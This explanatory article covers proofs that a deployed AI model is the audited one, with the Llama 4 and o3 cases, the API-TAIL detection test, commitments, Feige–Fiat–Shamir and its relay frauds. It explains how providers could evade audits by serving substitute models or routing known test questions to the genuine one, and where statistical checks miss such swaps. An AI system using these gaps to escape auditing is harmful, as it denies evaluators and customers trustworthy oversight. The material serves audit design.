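# Zero-knowledge identification, proofs of model identity, and the record of custom hard problems

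## The gap between the audited model and the one that answers

A proof of model identity uses cryptography to check that the AI model answering a question is the same one that somebody tested earlier, without revealing the model. A language model consists of weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training, and fairly ordinary software that runs them. A company saves many versions of the weights, called checkpoints, while developing a product, and an outside evaluator tests one of them. When the public later sends questions to a website or programming interface (API), the text that comes back does not show which weights produced it.

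Cryptographers worked on a closely related problem in the 1980s, when they asked how a person could prove they knew a secret without revealing it. The Feige–Fiat–Shamir scheme was an early, practical answer, and proofs about AI models still use its basic ideas. Other researchers built similar schemes on mathematical problems of their own choosing, and attackers broke several of those schemes. That record is a reason to look closely at what the newer proofs assume.

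*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a provider can save money by answering with a smaller model or a lower-precision copy of the right one. It might also reroute requests to another version when servers are busy, without any bad intent. A dishonest provider could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Customers see neither the weights nor the servers, and evaluators cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one the company serves (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). The problem has become pressing because SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

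### Two models that changed between test and release

On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. The announcement, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), gave a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous replies and vote for the better one. That score came from a different model than the one released, which Meta disclosed only briefly, by labeling the tested model an "experimental chat version". Three days later LMArena published a statement, which the software developer and blogger Willison (2025) quoted at length. LMArena described the tested version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. It also released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. According to the newsletter AINews, that version ranked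 below several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The other case is OpenAI's o3. In December 2024 the nonprofit ARC Prize tested a preview of it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy and AI models then found hard. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported scores of 75.7% within a fixed computing budget and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI released o3 to the public the following April. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported that the public model scored 41% on its low reasoning setting and 53% on medium. OpenAI confirmed that the public o3 was a different model. It accepted images, while the preview took only text. OpenAI had also tuned it for chat and products, and it used less computation per question. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but had not trained the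 public model on it directly.

The drop from 76% to 41% can't be attributed to changed weights alone, because the computing budgets also differed. Neither test was a safety audit, but both cases show how outsiders learn of such a mismatch. Maverick's weights were public, so anyone could run them, and OpenAI disclosed the mismatch for o3. Outsiders have neither source of information when a model is closed and its company says nothing.

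A single product name can also cover many models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 43 private models from Meta on LMArena's leaderboards, 27 on the overall leaderboard and 16 more on the image leaderboard. LMArena, since renamed Arena, now requires the provider of a model scored shortly before release to confirm in writing that it is identical to the one the provider intends to release. This rule appears in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026. If the two models turn out to differ, Arena takes the model off the leaderboard until it can test again. A later version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps the rule. Neither version names a technical check, so in practice the leaderboard relies on the provider's word.

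### What the text alone can reveal

An auditor could try to recognise a model by its writing. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, is a statistical test that does this. The auditor sends, say, 200 questions and scores how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it. Honest providers run the same weights with different settings, which shifts the scores of all the replies together. The test first corrects for that shift by fitting one temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. It then counts the replies that still score more than three standard deviations above what is typical for the advertised model, and the auditor flags the provider if there are too many.

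The test works fairly well. The researchers tried it on 26 honest services and on constructed mixtures in which a cheaper model wrote one reply in ten. The false-alarm rate never exceeded 0.069, and in 13 of 16 settings the test caught the mixture with a probability of at least 0.69. In one of the failures, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. The test caught it with probability 0.00, and doubling the number of questions to 400 did not help. When another company hosted the same older release, the probability was 0.69. The test seems to respond partly to how a host runs a model, as well as to which weights it runs.

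Even with perfect statistics, the test would have two limits. The auditor needs a copy of the advertised weights to compute the scores, and no outsider has the weights of the largest companies' closed models. The result also applies only to a batch of replies as a whole. A provider that substitutes one reply in ten may fail the test, but the customer still cannot tell which replies came from the cheaper model.

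### Three claims in one sentence

"The deployed model is the audited one" sounds like a single claim. It contains three, and a proof of one need not be a proof of the others:

- The possession claim: the provider possesses the audited weights.
- The audit claim: the auditor ran the audit on those weights.
- The reply claim: this particular reply came from those weights.

A provider can hold the audited weights on a disk and serve something else, so possession does not establish the reply claim. The audit claim can fail less obviously. An auditor who tests through an API is in the same position as a customer, so the provider could answer the audit with a careful, expensive model that it never intends to sell. The reply claim has to concern one particular reply because a provider can serve a mixture of models, as in the *API-TAIL* experiments, where most customers get the right one.

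All three claims concern weights. They don't establish whether the audit's questions were good or what settings the model runs with. If OpenAI had released exactly the weights that ARC Prize tested, but with less computation per question, all three claims could have been true and the scores would probably still have fallen.

### The vocabulary of proofs, with a Sudoku

Suppose Anna has solved a Sudoku and wants to convince Ben, who doubts it, without revealing the solution. In cryptography, Anna is the prover, Ben is the verifier, and the completed grid is the witness, the secret information that makes Anna's claim true. For an AI model, the prover is usually the provider, the verifier is an auditor or a user, and the witness is the weights.

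Anna picks a secret code that swaps the digits around, so that, for example, every 1 becomes a 7 and every 2 becomes a 4. She writes her coded solution on 81 slips of paper, seals each slip in its own envelope and lays the envelopes out as a grid. Ben chooses one of 28 checks: one of the nine rows, one of the nine columns, one of the nine boxes, or the clues that the newspaper printed. For a row, column or box, Anna opens the nine envelopes and Ben checks that they contain nine different digits. For the clues, she opens the envelopes on the printed cells, and Ben checks that equal clues have become equal digits and different clues have become different digits. Then Anna chooses a new code, seals new envelopes, and they play again.

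Each envelope is a commitment, a value that fixes hidden data. It needs two properties. Hiding means that Ben cannot learn the digit from the sealed envelope. Binding means that Anna cannot change the digit once the envelope is on the table. In the digital version, as Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) define it in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, the prover computes

com = Commit(m; ρ),

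where m is the message and ρ is a fresh random number. The random number matters a great deal here. A slip holds one of only nine digits, and without ρ Ben could compute all nine possible commitments and see which one matches. No commitment can be both hiding and binding against an opponent with unlimited computing power, so at least one of the properties always depends on some calculation being too long to carry out.

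Soundness means that a cheating prover is accepted only with a small, stated probability. If Anna has no solution, whatever she seals in the envelopes must fail at least one of the 28 checks. Ben picks a failing check with probability at least 1/28, so Anna survives a round with probability at most 27/28. One round is a poor test, but the probabilities multiply, and after 380 rounds a cheat's chance of surviving is at most (27/28)³⁸⁰, just under one in a million.

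Ben already knows that a newspaper Sudoku has a solution, but he wants to know whether Anna has it. For this he needs a proof of knowledge, which means that the witness, here the solution, could be computed from any prover who succeeds. Suppose Ben could stop the game just after Anna has laid out the envelopes, ask for one check, then wind time back to the same moment and ask for the next. If Anna would pass all 28 checks, the opened slips would together make up the whole coded grid, and the printed clues would give away the code. Ben could then work out the solution from Anna's answers, and in that sense she must know it. He cannot wind back time, but the thought experiment is a way to reason about what Anna must have if she succeeds. Luck and colleagues call this property knowledge soundness, and proofs about AI models typically require it because some set of weights behind a commitment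 always exists in principle, and the auditor wants to know whether the provider has it.

Zero-knowledge means that Ben learns nothing except that the claim is true. The standard argument for this uses simulation, which avoids having to rule out every inference Ben might draw. Without Anna or the solution, Ben could choose a check first and then fill the envelopes to pass it, using nine different digits in random order for a row, or a random coding of the clues. The opened slips would look exactly like those in a real game, because Anna's secret code makes her digits random too. Ben could therefore have produced everything he sees in the real game without Anna, so he cannot have learned anything about the solution from it.

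The same game can serve as an identification scheme. Anna fills in a grid, blanks out most of the cells and publishes the resulting puzzle under her name as her public key. Anyone who passes the test is presumably Anna. An impersonator would have to pass without knowing her solution. Feige–Fiat–Shamir has the same general form but uses square roots instead of a Sudoku.

The argument about winding back time shows that anyone who could reliably pass as Anna could also be made to yield a solution to her puzzle, so impersonating her is at least as hard as solving it. This kind of argument is called a reduction, a proof that anyone who breaks a scheme could also solve a stated mathematical problem. A reduction doesn't show that the problem itself is hard. If Anna's puzzle is easy, she is unsafe even though the reduction is correct. A newspaper Sudoku, for example, wouldn't protect her, because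 a computer can solve one in well under a second.

Using a bigger grid may not be enough to stop an impersonator. Sudoku on grids of unlimited size is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard, in the worst case, as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. A method that quickly solved every Sudoku would also quickly solve all of those problems, and most experts believe no such method exists. But a particular puzzle, or even most puzzles, could still be easy. An impersonator only needs to solve the one Anna published, which she made by a particular recipe, starting from a finished grid. Her scheme therefore needs average-case hardness, meaning hardness on instances drawn at random in the way that keys are generated. Designers of identification schemes have repeatedly had good evidence of worst-case hardness and much weaker evidence of average-case hardness.

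### What a published hash of the weights establishes

A much simpler remedy than any of this would be to publish a hash of the audited weights. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same one. The hash therefore fixes a version. If Meta had published the hash of the checkpoint that scored 1417, anyone who downloaded Maverick could have computed the hash of their own copy and seen that the two differed. (They would also differ if Meta had merely saved the same numbers in another file format, so a mismatch calls for an explanation and is not proof of a swap.)

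This works only for somebody who has the file. The European Union's *Model Documentation Form* reflects this limitation. It asks providers of general-purpose models for evidence of a model's authenticity, and its examples are a secure hash for distributed models and the service's web address for models offered as a service. The address identifies where the replies come from but gives no information about the weights behind them.

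In the Sudoku example, suppose Anna leaves her sealed envelopes on Ben's table, goes home, and reads out digits over the telephone. The envelopes still commit her to one grid, but Ben cannot tell whether she is reading from it. A provider can likewise publish the correct hash, keep the matching file, and run a different one. Publishing the hash does not prove that the provider has the matching file either, since anyone can copy a short string from a web page.

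A plain hash also falls short of a full commitment, because it contains no random number. Anyone who already has a candidate file can hash it to test whether it is the hidden model, even though nobody could guess billions of weights from scratch. A competitor might confirm this way that a leaked copy is genuine, or a customer might discover that an expensive "proprietary" model is a free one under a new name.

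The reply claim requires a link between the fixed weights and the words that arrive on the user's screen. Luck and colleagues illustrate the usual plan with an insurance company that uses a private model to approve or deny claims. The company publishes a commitment to its model, and the auditor tests the committed model and may sign the commitment. Each later decision reaches the customer with a zero-knowledge proof that the company computed it by running the committed model on the customer's own data. This proof, called a proof of inference, keeps the model hidden. Until recently, such proofs were far too slow to consider for large language models. Hardware attestation can also provide the link. A chip in the server signs a statement about the code it is running, and the customer trusts the chip's manufacturer instead of checking a proof of the computation.

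## Feige–Fiat–Shamir: proving identity with square roots

In the mid-1980s Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir, two computer scientists at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, wanted a smart card that could prove its owner's identity to a shop the owner had no reason to trust. A password or card number would not work, because the shop would see it and could reuse it. *How To Prove Yourself*, which they presented at the CRYPTO conference in 1986, replaced the number with a short exchange of questions and answers. The exchange has the same form as Anna's Sudoku game, with square roots in place of the puzzle, and it required little enough computation for the weak chips of the time. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Identity* (Feige, Fiat and Shamir, 1988) gave the scheme its best-known form and formally defined what it means to prove that one knows something.

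### One secret, one round

The calculations are modulo n, which means only the remainder after division by n counts. The modulus n is the product of two large primes, p and q. A real modulus has hundreds of digits, but n = 7 × 11 = 77 is big enough to show every step.

Squaring a number modulo n is easy, but finding a square root modulo n is as hard as factoring n for anyone who doesn't know the primes p and q. With ordinary numbers, one can narrow down a square root by guessing, because a bigger number has a bigger square. Modulo 77, the squares jump around (9² is 81, which leaves a remainder of 4), so a wrong guess doesn't show whether to try a larger or smaller number. Anyone who knows p and q can quickly take the root modulo each prime and combine the results.

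Anna's secret is s = 9. Its square is 4 modulo 77, and she publishes the inverse of that, v = 58, because 4 × 58 = 232 = 3 × 77 + 1. To prove to Ben that she knows s, she plays rounds of four steps:

1. Anna picks a random number r, here 10, and sends its square, x = 100 mod 77 = 23.
2. Ben sends a challenge, which is a random bit, 0 or 1.
3. If the challenge is 0, Anna answers y = r = 10. If it is 1, she answers y = r × s = 90 mod 77 = 13.
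4. Ben squares the answer. For challenge 1 he also multiplies by v. Either way he should get x.

Both answers pass. For challenge 0, 10² = 100, which leaves 23 when divided by 77. For challenge 1, 13² = 169, which leaves 15, and 15 × 58 = 870, which also leaves 23. The value x serves the same purpose as the sealed envelopes in the Sudoku game, because Anna has to send it before she knows what Ben will ask.

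An impersonator can prepare for either challenge, but not both. They can prepare for 0 by sending the square of a number they know. They can prepare for 1 by choosing the answer first, say y = 3, and sending x = 3² × 58 = 522 ≡ 60 (mod 77). If Ben then asks 1, the answer 3 passes his check, although the impersonator doesn't know that s is 9. If he asks 0, they need a square root of 60 modulo 77 and don't have one. They therefore pass the round with probability 1/2.

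### The protocols of 1986 and 1988

At one bit per round, Ben needs twenty rounds to bring a cheat's chances down to one in a million. Fiat and Shamir got there faster by giving each card k secrets, s₁ to sₖ, with a public value vⱼ = 1/sⱼ² for each. Ben now sends k random bits at once, e₁ to eₖ. Anna answers with

y = r × (the product of all sⱼ with eⱼ = 1) mod n,

and Ben checks that

x = y² × (the product of all vⱼ with eⱼ = 1) mod n.

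A cheat has to guess all k bits in advance, which works with probability 2⁻ᵏ per round and 2⁻ᵏᵗ over t rounds.

The paper's standard choice is k = 5 and t = 4, which gives a cheating probability of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. Each side then does 14 modular multiplications on average, compared with 768 for the older RSA scheme. The two sides exchange 323 bytes, and the secrets take up 320 bytes on the card. A card with more memory could hold 18 secrets and use challenges containing at most three ones. Ben then has 988 possible questions per round, so two rounds give about the same security with an average of 7.6 multiplications and 165 bytes exchanged.

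One in a million sounds weak for cryptography, where attackers can usually make trillions of guesses. But this impersonator has to guess live, in front of a verifier. Fiat and Shamir worked out that if a failed attempt only costs the cheat a one-dollar card, each success costs about a million dollars. At 2⁻³⁰, somebody who tried a thousand times a day would get through once in 3,000 years. Faster computers don't change these figures as long as n stays out of reach. (The same paper also replaced Ben's questions with the output of a public function, now called the Fiat–Shamir transform, and there it raised kt from 20 to at least 72, because a forger can retry in private.)

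In the 1986 version, a trusted centre, such as a government or a credit card company, issues the cards and knows p and q. It puts the holder's name, expiry date and other details into a string and applies a public scrambling function to it to get candidate values vⱼ. It keeps the values that have square roots and stores the roots on the card. Shops need no directory of customers because they can recompute the public values from the string. However, the centre could impersonate any cardholder.

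In the 1988 scheme, the centre only publishes n and can then close. Users choose their own secrets and publish the matching values in a directory. They also give each public value a random sign, so vⱼ = +1/sⱼ² or −1/sⱼ², and Anna sends x = +r² or −r². In the small example she would publish either 58 or −58, which is 19 modulo 77. Only one is a square modulo 77, and nobody can tell which without the factors of n. This works because p and q both leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, as 7 and 11 do.

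The sign lets the protocol meet a stricter idea of zero-knowledge. In the 1986 version Ben learns only that v is a square, while in the 1988 version he learns nothing about v, only that Anna knows a root of it or of its negative. Feige and colleagues compared this to a mathematician who proves to a sceptic that she has settled Fermat's last theorem, then still open, without revealing whether she has a proof or a counterexample.

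With the random signs, Anna's roots exist for every permissible public value, so proving that they exist would not show that she knows them, as with the newspaper Sudoku. The paper therefore defines what it means for a machine to know a secret. A machine knows a secret if some efficient procedure that can restart the machine and question it again can compute the secret from its answers.

### Computing the secret from two answers

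Normally Ben gets only one answer per x. Suppose, as in the Sudoku thought experiment, that he can rewind time to the moment he received x = 23 and ask the other question. He then has both answers, 10 and 13, and can divide 13 by 10. Modulo 77, dividing by 10 is the same as multiplying by 54, since 10 × 54 = 540, which leaves remainder 1. Multiplying 13 by 54 gives 702, which leaves remainder 9. The division cancels the random r, so 9 is Anna's secret. Cryptographers call such a procedure an extractor.

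If a faulty card used r = 10 in two different rounds and received both challenges, anyone listening could do the same division without rewinding the card. The scheme's security therefore depends on using a fresh r in every round.

With k secrets, the extractor pairs challenges that differ in only one bit. For k = 5, the 32 possible challenges form 16 pairs that differ only in the first bit. A prover who can answer 17 or more of the 32 can answer both challenges in at least one pair, and dividing those two answers gives s₁. Pairing by each of the other bits gives the other secrets. An impersonator who could never answer more than three quarters of the challenges in a round would survive t rounds with probability at most (3/4)ᵗ, which becomes tiny as t grows. So an impersonator with a reasonable success rate must reach some round where it can answer more than three quarters of the challenges,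 which is enough for the extractor to recover every secret.

This theorem requires only that n has the right form and that the extractor can restart the prover with the same random numbers. It does not assume that any problem is hard. But it applies only to large t. With the recommended four rounds, (3/4)⁴ is about 0.32, so the argument does not apply to an impersonator who succeeds one time in ten. The conference version, *Zero Knowledge Proofs of Identity* (Feige, Fiat and Shamir, 1987), covers this case with a sharper result. Anyone can cheat with probability 2⁻ᵏᵗ by guessing, but doubling that probability requires the ability to factor n.

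### From impersonation to factoring

The extractor shows that a successful impersonator knows a square root, and the reduction shows that such an impersonator could be used to factor n. The reduction depends on a square modulo 77 having four roots, not two. For example, the roots of 4 are 2, 9, 68 and 75, because 4 has two roots modulo 7 and two modulo 11, and these combine in four ways.

Suppose a program can impersonate Anna after observing her identify herself many times. Someone who wants to factor 77 can use it. They choose s = 9, publish v = 58 and play Anna's part honestly for as many rounds as the program needs to observe. Then they let it impersonate Anna and use the extractor to get a square root of 4 from it.

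The program cannot determine which of the four roots its opponent is using. In the example, the messages x = 23 and y = 13 fit s = 9 with r = 10, but they also fit s = 2 with r = 45, since 45² = 2,025 leaves 23 and 45 × 2 = 90 leaves 13. Because r is random, both pairs are equally likely. So half the time the extracted root is 9 or 68, which is useless, and half the time it is 2 or 75.

If the root is 2, the greatest common divisor of 9 − 2 and 77 is 7, which factors n. The roots 2 and 9 leave the same remainder modulo 7 but different remainders modulo 11, so their difference is a multiple of 7 and not of 11. The same reasoning applies when n is large. Repeating the procedure a few times makes success almost certain.

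The theorem assumes that factoring is infeasible for moduli generated the way the centre generates them, which is the average-case assumption that an identification scheme needs. Modular square roots are also random self-reducible. Someone who could take the roots of only 1% of the squares modulo n could take any root, by multiplying the target by random squares until the product fell into the easy 1%. So if n is hard to factor, Anna doesn't have to worry that her randomly chosen v is one of the easy ones. The theorem also assumes that no one who might impersonate Anna knows p and q, so it doesn't protect her if the centre secretly keeps them or someone steals them.

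The guarantee is also weakened because turning an impersonator into a factoring algorithm adds steps. The 1987 paper gives an example with kt = 20, in which the attacker has watched 2²⁰ proofs and runs for at most 2⁸⁰ steps. Such an attacker can't succeed with probability noticeably above one in a million unless someone can factor n in 2¹⁰⁰ steps. If n is easier to factor than that, the example guarantees nothing, even if nobody knows of an attack on the scheme.

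### Writing the conversation without Anna

As in the Sudoku game, the zero-knowledge proof uses the impersonator's trick to show that Anna is safe. Ben can write down a conversation with her on his own by choosing the challenge and the answer first. With challenge 1 and y = 3 he gets x = 60, as before, and a real round is as likely to produce the record "60, 1, 3" as Ben's method is.

A dishonest Ben might choose his challenge after looking at x, perhaps by a rule designed to draw out information. The simulator, the procedure that writes the fake conversation, therefore guesses his challenge in advance, and when the guess is wrong it rewinds and tries again. With k bits per round, each round takes about 2ᵏ tries, so k = 5 and t = 4 rounds take about 128 tries in all.

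Zero-knowledge therefore needs a small k and rounds played one after another, though again it needs no assumption about factoring. If Anna sends all her x values at once and Ben replies with all his challenges, the simulator has to guess every bit together, which takes about a million tries for kt = 20 and twice as many for each further bit. This parallel version is faster in practice because the two sides wait for each other only once. Feige and colleagues said it isn't known to be zero-knowledge, but they proved that whatever Ben may learn from Anna doesn't help him impersonate her. Even a Ben with unlimited computing power can't tell which of the four roots she uses, so the reduction to factoring still works.

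### Guillou–Quisquater, Schnorr and Okamoto

Other cryptographers soon changed the arithmetic but kept the pattern of commitment, challenge and response. In 1988, Louis Guillou and Jean-Jacques Quisquater replaced the square with a higher power. Anna publishes v = 1/sᵉ for a large prime e and sends x = rᵉ. Ben sends a number c below e as his challenge, Anna answers y = r × sᶜ, and Ben checks that yᵉ × vᶜ = x. A cheat succeeds with probability 1/e, so one secret and one round can give the same security as five secrets and four rounds. Anna saves memory and communication but does more multiplications.

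Claus Schnorr's 1989 scheme relies on the discrete logarithm problem instead of factoring. It uses a fixed number g whose powers repeat after m steps, where m is a large prime. Anna's secret is an exponent s, and her public value is v = g⁻ˢ. Finding s from v is the discrete logarithm problem. Anna sends x = gʳ and answers a challenge c with y = r + c × s mod m, and Ben checks that gʸ × vᶜ = x. Anyone who has two answers y and y′ to different challenges c and c′ on the same x can compute s = (y − y′)/(c − c′) mod m.

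Only part of the proof carries over to Guillou–Quisquater and Schnorr. In the reduction to factoring, the extracted root differed half the time from the one Anna's stand-in had used, and the difference between the two gave a factor. In those two schemes, each public value has only one secret, so an extracted secret would be the one the stand-in already had. Both schemes are safe against an impersonator who has only Anna's public key, provided their underlying problems are hard. In 2002, Mihir Bellare and Adriana Palacio proved them safe against an impersonator who has questioned Anna first, but that proof needs stronger and less familiar assumptions.

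Tatsuaki Okamoto had repaired this in 1992 by giving Anna two secret exponents. Her public value is v = g⁻ˢ¹ × h⁻ˢ², where g and h are fixed numbers and nobody knows which power of g equals h. Now m different pairs of secrets fit the same v, and Anna's answers don't reveal which pair she has. A pair extracted from an impersonator will almost certainly differ from hers, and the two pairs together give the discrete logarithm of h. So anyone who could impersonate Anna, even after questioning her, could solve the ordinary discrete logarithm problem. Okamoto's scheme is slightly less efficient than Schnorr's, but it has the same kind of proof as Feige–Fiat–Shamir.

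### What the factoring assumption is worth in 2026

Fiat and Shamir recommended a modulus of at least 512 bits and thought this left an adequate margin for foreseeable progress. Researchers factored a 512-bit challenge number in 1999.

Stephen Weis of Anthropic set the current factoring record, 896 bits, on 19 September 2026 using the company's AI, Claude. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the number and its two prime factors, so anyone can check the result by multiplying. The previous record, 862 bits, was 16 days old (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). Before that, the record had been 829 bits since 2020. Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs), and the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*). In November, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to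 Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, had found a cheaper way to factor 1024-bit keys. Keys of 2048 bits and more remain secure.

Extrapolating from the September run, the anonymous tracking site *Is RSA broken?* estimates that factoring a 1024-bit modulus would take about 30 times as much work, or roughly 900 GPU-years, which a large cloud company could supply. A 2048-bit modulus would take about 35 billion times as much work as the September run. These are order-of-magnitude estimates that ignore practical bottlenecks, but the gap between them is so wide that even a large error wouldn't matter much.

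They also show what modulus size the example in the 1987 paper requires. By the site's formula, factoring takes about 2⁸² operations for 896 bits and 2¹¹⁷ for 2048 bits. Multiplying the 896-bit figure by the factor of 30 gives about 2⁸⁷ for 1024 bits. Of these, only the 2048-bit modulus clearly takes more than the 2¹⁰⁰ steps in the guarantee to factor. A designer who wanted to rely on the theorem, and not just on the absence of a known attack, would have to rule out 1024 bits even if nobody had the GPUs to factor a modulus of that size.

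Identification is less exposed than encryption to a future break. Someone who records encrypted messages today can read them once the key is broken, but someone who factors n in 2040 can't impersonate Anna in 2026. However, all users of the Feige–Fiat–Shamir scheme can share one modulus, so a single factorisation would let an attacker impersonate every one of them. An attacker might well spend 900 GPU-years on that.

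A large quantum computer would break all four schemes, since Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm finds both prime factors and discrete logarithms. Physics World's *new findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* reports that the estimated size of the machine needed to break 2048-bit RSA has fallen from tens of millions of quantum bits, and *Is RSA broken?* cites a 2025 estimate of under a million. No such machine exists yet, but the US standards agency NIST plans to deprecate RSA after 2030 and disallow it after 2035.

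### The restaurant and the jeweller

Shamir told the *New York Times* in 1987 that he could go to a Mafia-owned store a million times and its owners still wouldn't be able to pass as him. Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio responded in *Special Uses and Abuses of the Fiat-Shamir Passport Protocol* by describing how the owners could impersonate him.

Anna is about to pay for dinner at a mafia-owned restaurant. Across town, the owner's accomplice is choosing a diamond at a jeweller's and claiming to be Anna. When the jeweller's machine sends a challenge, the accomplice's fake card relays it by radio to the restaurant's machine, which passes it to Anna's card. Her card's response returns the same way. After the last round, the jeweller believes the accomplice is Anna.

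The mafia fraud is consistent with the theorems. The restaurant learns nothing about Anna's secret, and the answers it relayed are useless once she has left. The extractor's guarantee also holds, because Anna, who knows the secret, is answering the jeweller's questions from across town. Feige and colleagues had analysed an impersonator who questioned Anna many times beforehand, but in the mafia fraud the impersonator is still questioning her while posing as her.

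Bengio, Brassard and colleagues (1991), in *Secure Implementation of Identification Systems*, compared the fraud to playing chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other board. They also described a version in which Anna cooperates, staying at home and answering a border officer's questions by radio so that a terrorist can enter the country under her name. She can also lend out her secret. Desmedt and colleagues pointed out that renting a passport to a traveller gives the owner a perfect alibi, because border guards abroad will swear that she was there. The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons had earlier written that a system that doesn't check the person "is identifying the key rather than the individual".

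Bengio and colleagues showed that making the shop identify itself to Anna as well doesn't help, since the accomplices can relay those messages too. They proposed that the shop cut the radio link by shutting Anna's card in a Faraday cage, a metal box that blocks radio waves, until the protocol has finished. An honest jeweller's cage would isolate the accomplice's card, so the fraud would fail even if the restaurant cheated. The cage also stops the fraud with a willing Anna, though the designers had to worry about ultrasound and about hostile cards that might drill through the box. They acknowledged that other published solutions were probably more practical, and that Thomas Beth and Yvo Desmedt had found two in 1990 that covered both frauds.

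Bengio and colleagues suggested a different remedy for lending. An authority would generate the secrets and seal each one in a tamper-proof card, so that not even the owner knows it. Anna could not copy her secret for a friend, but she could still hand over the card. Only a check of her body would prevent that, and they observed that a perfect check would make the mathematics unnecessary, because Anna could say "Hi! I am A" and the officer would compare her with the entry in a public file.

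### A key is not a model

Suppose an AI company publishes a Feige–Fiat–Shamir public key under the name of its audited model and lets every customer run the protocol before asking a question. The proof would be sound and would leak nothing, but it would show only that someone on the other end of the connection knows a few hundred bytes of secret numbers, not that the audited model is answering.

Those numbers have no connection with the weights, so the possession claim doesn't follow. The company could delete the audited model and keep the key. The protocol supports the audit claim slightly better. If the same key is used during the audit and afterwards, the auditor and the customers know they are dealing with the same key holder, but a website's security certificate already shows about as much. The protocol doesn't support the reply claim at all, because it ends before the customer asks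 anything.

Fiat and Shamir described an extension that ties a message to the proof. Anna scrambles the message together with x before sending the result, and Ben can confirm that the message came from her unaltered. A company could tie its replies to the key this way. The customer would know that the key holder had endorsed the text, but not which model produced it, because a key holder can endorse any model's output. The customer also couldn't prove the endorsement to a judge afterwards, because the exchange convinces only the person who took part in it.

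The frauds are also harder to stop here than at a border. The mafia fraud has an honest victim, Anna, who would gladly use a safer card. A company that secretly serves a cheaper model owns the key, so it is in the same position as the Anna who helps the terrorist. The server that writes the reply can pass the customer's challenges to the machine that stores the key, and customers on the internet can't put that server in a Faraday cage. A closed model also has no face to compare with a public file. Its writing style is the nearest equivalent, and *API-TAIL* could not tell one release from the previous one by style when the developer itself served the older model.

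The tamper-proof card has a closer parallel in hardware attestation, which also relies on a secret sealed in a chip where the chip's owner can't read it. The chip's manufacturer acts as the authority. Attestation provides evidence about a model only if the chip also reports what it is running.

There is no well-known proposal to apply the Feige–Fiat–Shamir family directly to AI models, and doing so wouldn't be enough, because the protocol proves only knowledge of square roots. A proof of the possession claim would need the weights as the witness, and a proof of the reply claim would have to cover the calculation that turned the customer's question into the reply.

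## Graph problems as a basis for identification, and two published breaks

The Feige–Fiat–Shamir scheme uses square roots, but its sequence of commitment, challenge and response also works with other problems. In *Zero-Knowledge Authentication Schemes from Actions on Graphs, Groups, or Rings* (2008), Dima Grigoriev and Vladimir Shpilrain turned that sequence into two general templates and proposed problems from graph theory and algebra to use in them. Several of these problems are NP-hard. Nobody has shown that factoring, which Feige–Fiat–Shamir relies on, is NP-hard, so the new schemes appeared to have a stronger foundation. Herish Abdullah and Mohammad Eftekhari then published attacks on two of the schemes in *Cryptanalysis and improvements on some graph-based authentication schemes* (2012), neither of which involves solving an NP-hard problem.

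### Two templates

The first template needs an operation that is easy to apply but hard to work out from its result. Anna publishes two objects, x and u = s(x), and keeps the operation s secret. In each round she picks a random operation t and sends Ben v = t(u). If Ben's challenge is 0, she reveals t, and he checks that it turns u into v. If the challenge is 1, she reveals the combined operation ts (s followed by t), and he checks that it turns x into v.

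For a small example using powers modulo a prime, take the prime 11, x = 2 and the secret s = 3, so u = 2³ = 8. If Anna picks t = 9, she sends v = 8⁹, which is 7 modulo 11. Her answer to challenge 0 is 9, and her answer to challenge 1 is 3 × 9 = 27. She can reduce 27 to 7 because powers modulo 11 repeat every ten steps, and 2⁷ = 128 is 7 modulo 11, which matches v. Anyone who had both answers could divide 7 by 9, modulo 10, and get the secret 3. Grigoriev and Shpilrain noted that impersonating Anna on this platform is equivalent to solving the discrete logarithm problem, which Schnorr's scheme also relies on.

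Their main interest was in graphs, which consist of points, called vertices, and edges that join some pairs of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the vertices of one turns it into the other, and the renaming is called an isomorphism. Anna can publish two isomorphic graphs as x and u and keep the isomorphism secret. With 1,000 vertices, her public key takes up 250 kilobytes and her secret about 10,000 bits. Alternatively, she can publish a small graph and a large one, and keep secret where the small graph occurs inside the large one. Finding it is the subgraph isomorphism problem, which is known to be NP-hard, while nobody knows whether graph isomorphism is NP-hard.

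In the second template, Anna's secret is a proof that an object has some property. In the main example, the object is a graph and the property is k-colourability, which means that its vertices can be coloured with at most k colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Anna publishes the graph and keeps the colouring secret. In each round she renames the vertices at random and sends Ben the renamed copy. She then reveals the renaming for challenge 0 or a colouring of the copy for challenge 1, so Ben never gets both in the same round.

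Anna makes her key by working backwards, as she did with the Sudoku. She divides the vertices into k groups and gives each group its own colour. She puts no edges inside a group, and she flips a coin to decide whether to join each pair of vertices from different groups.

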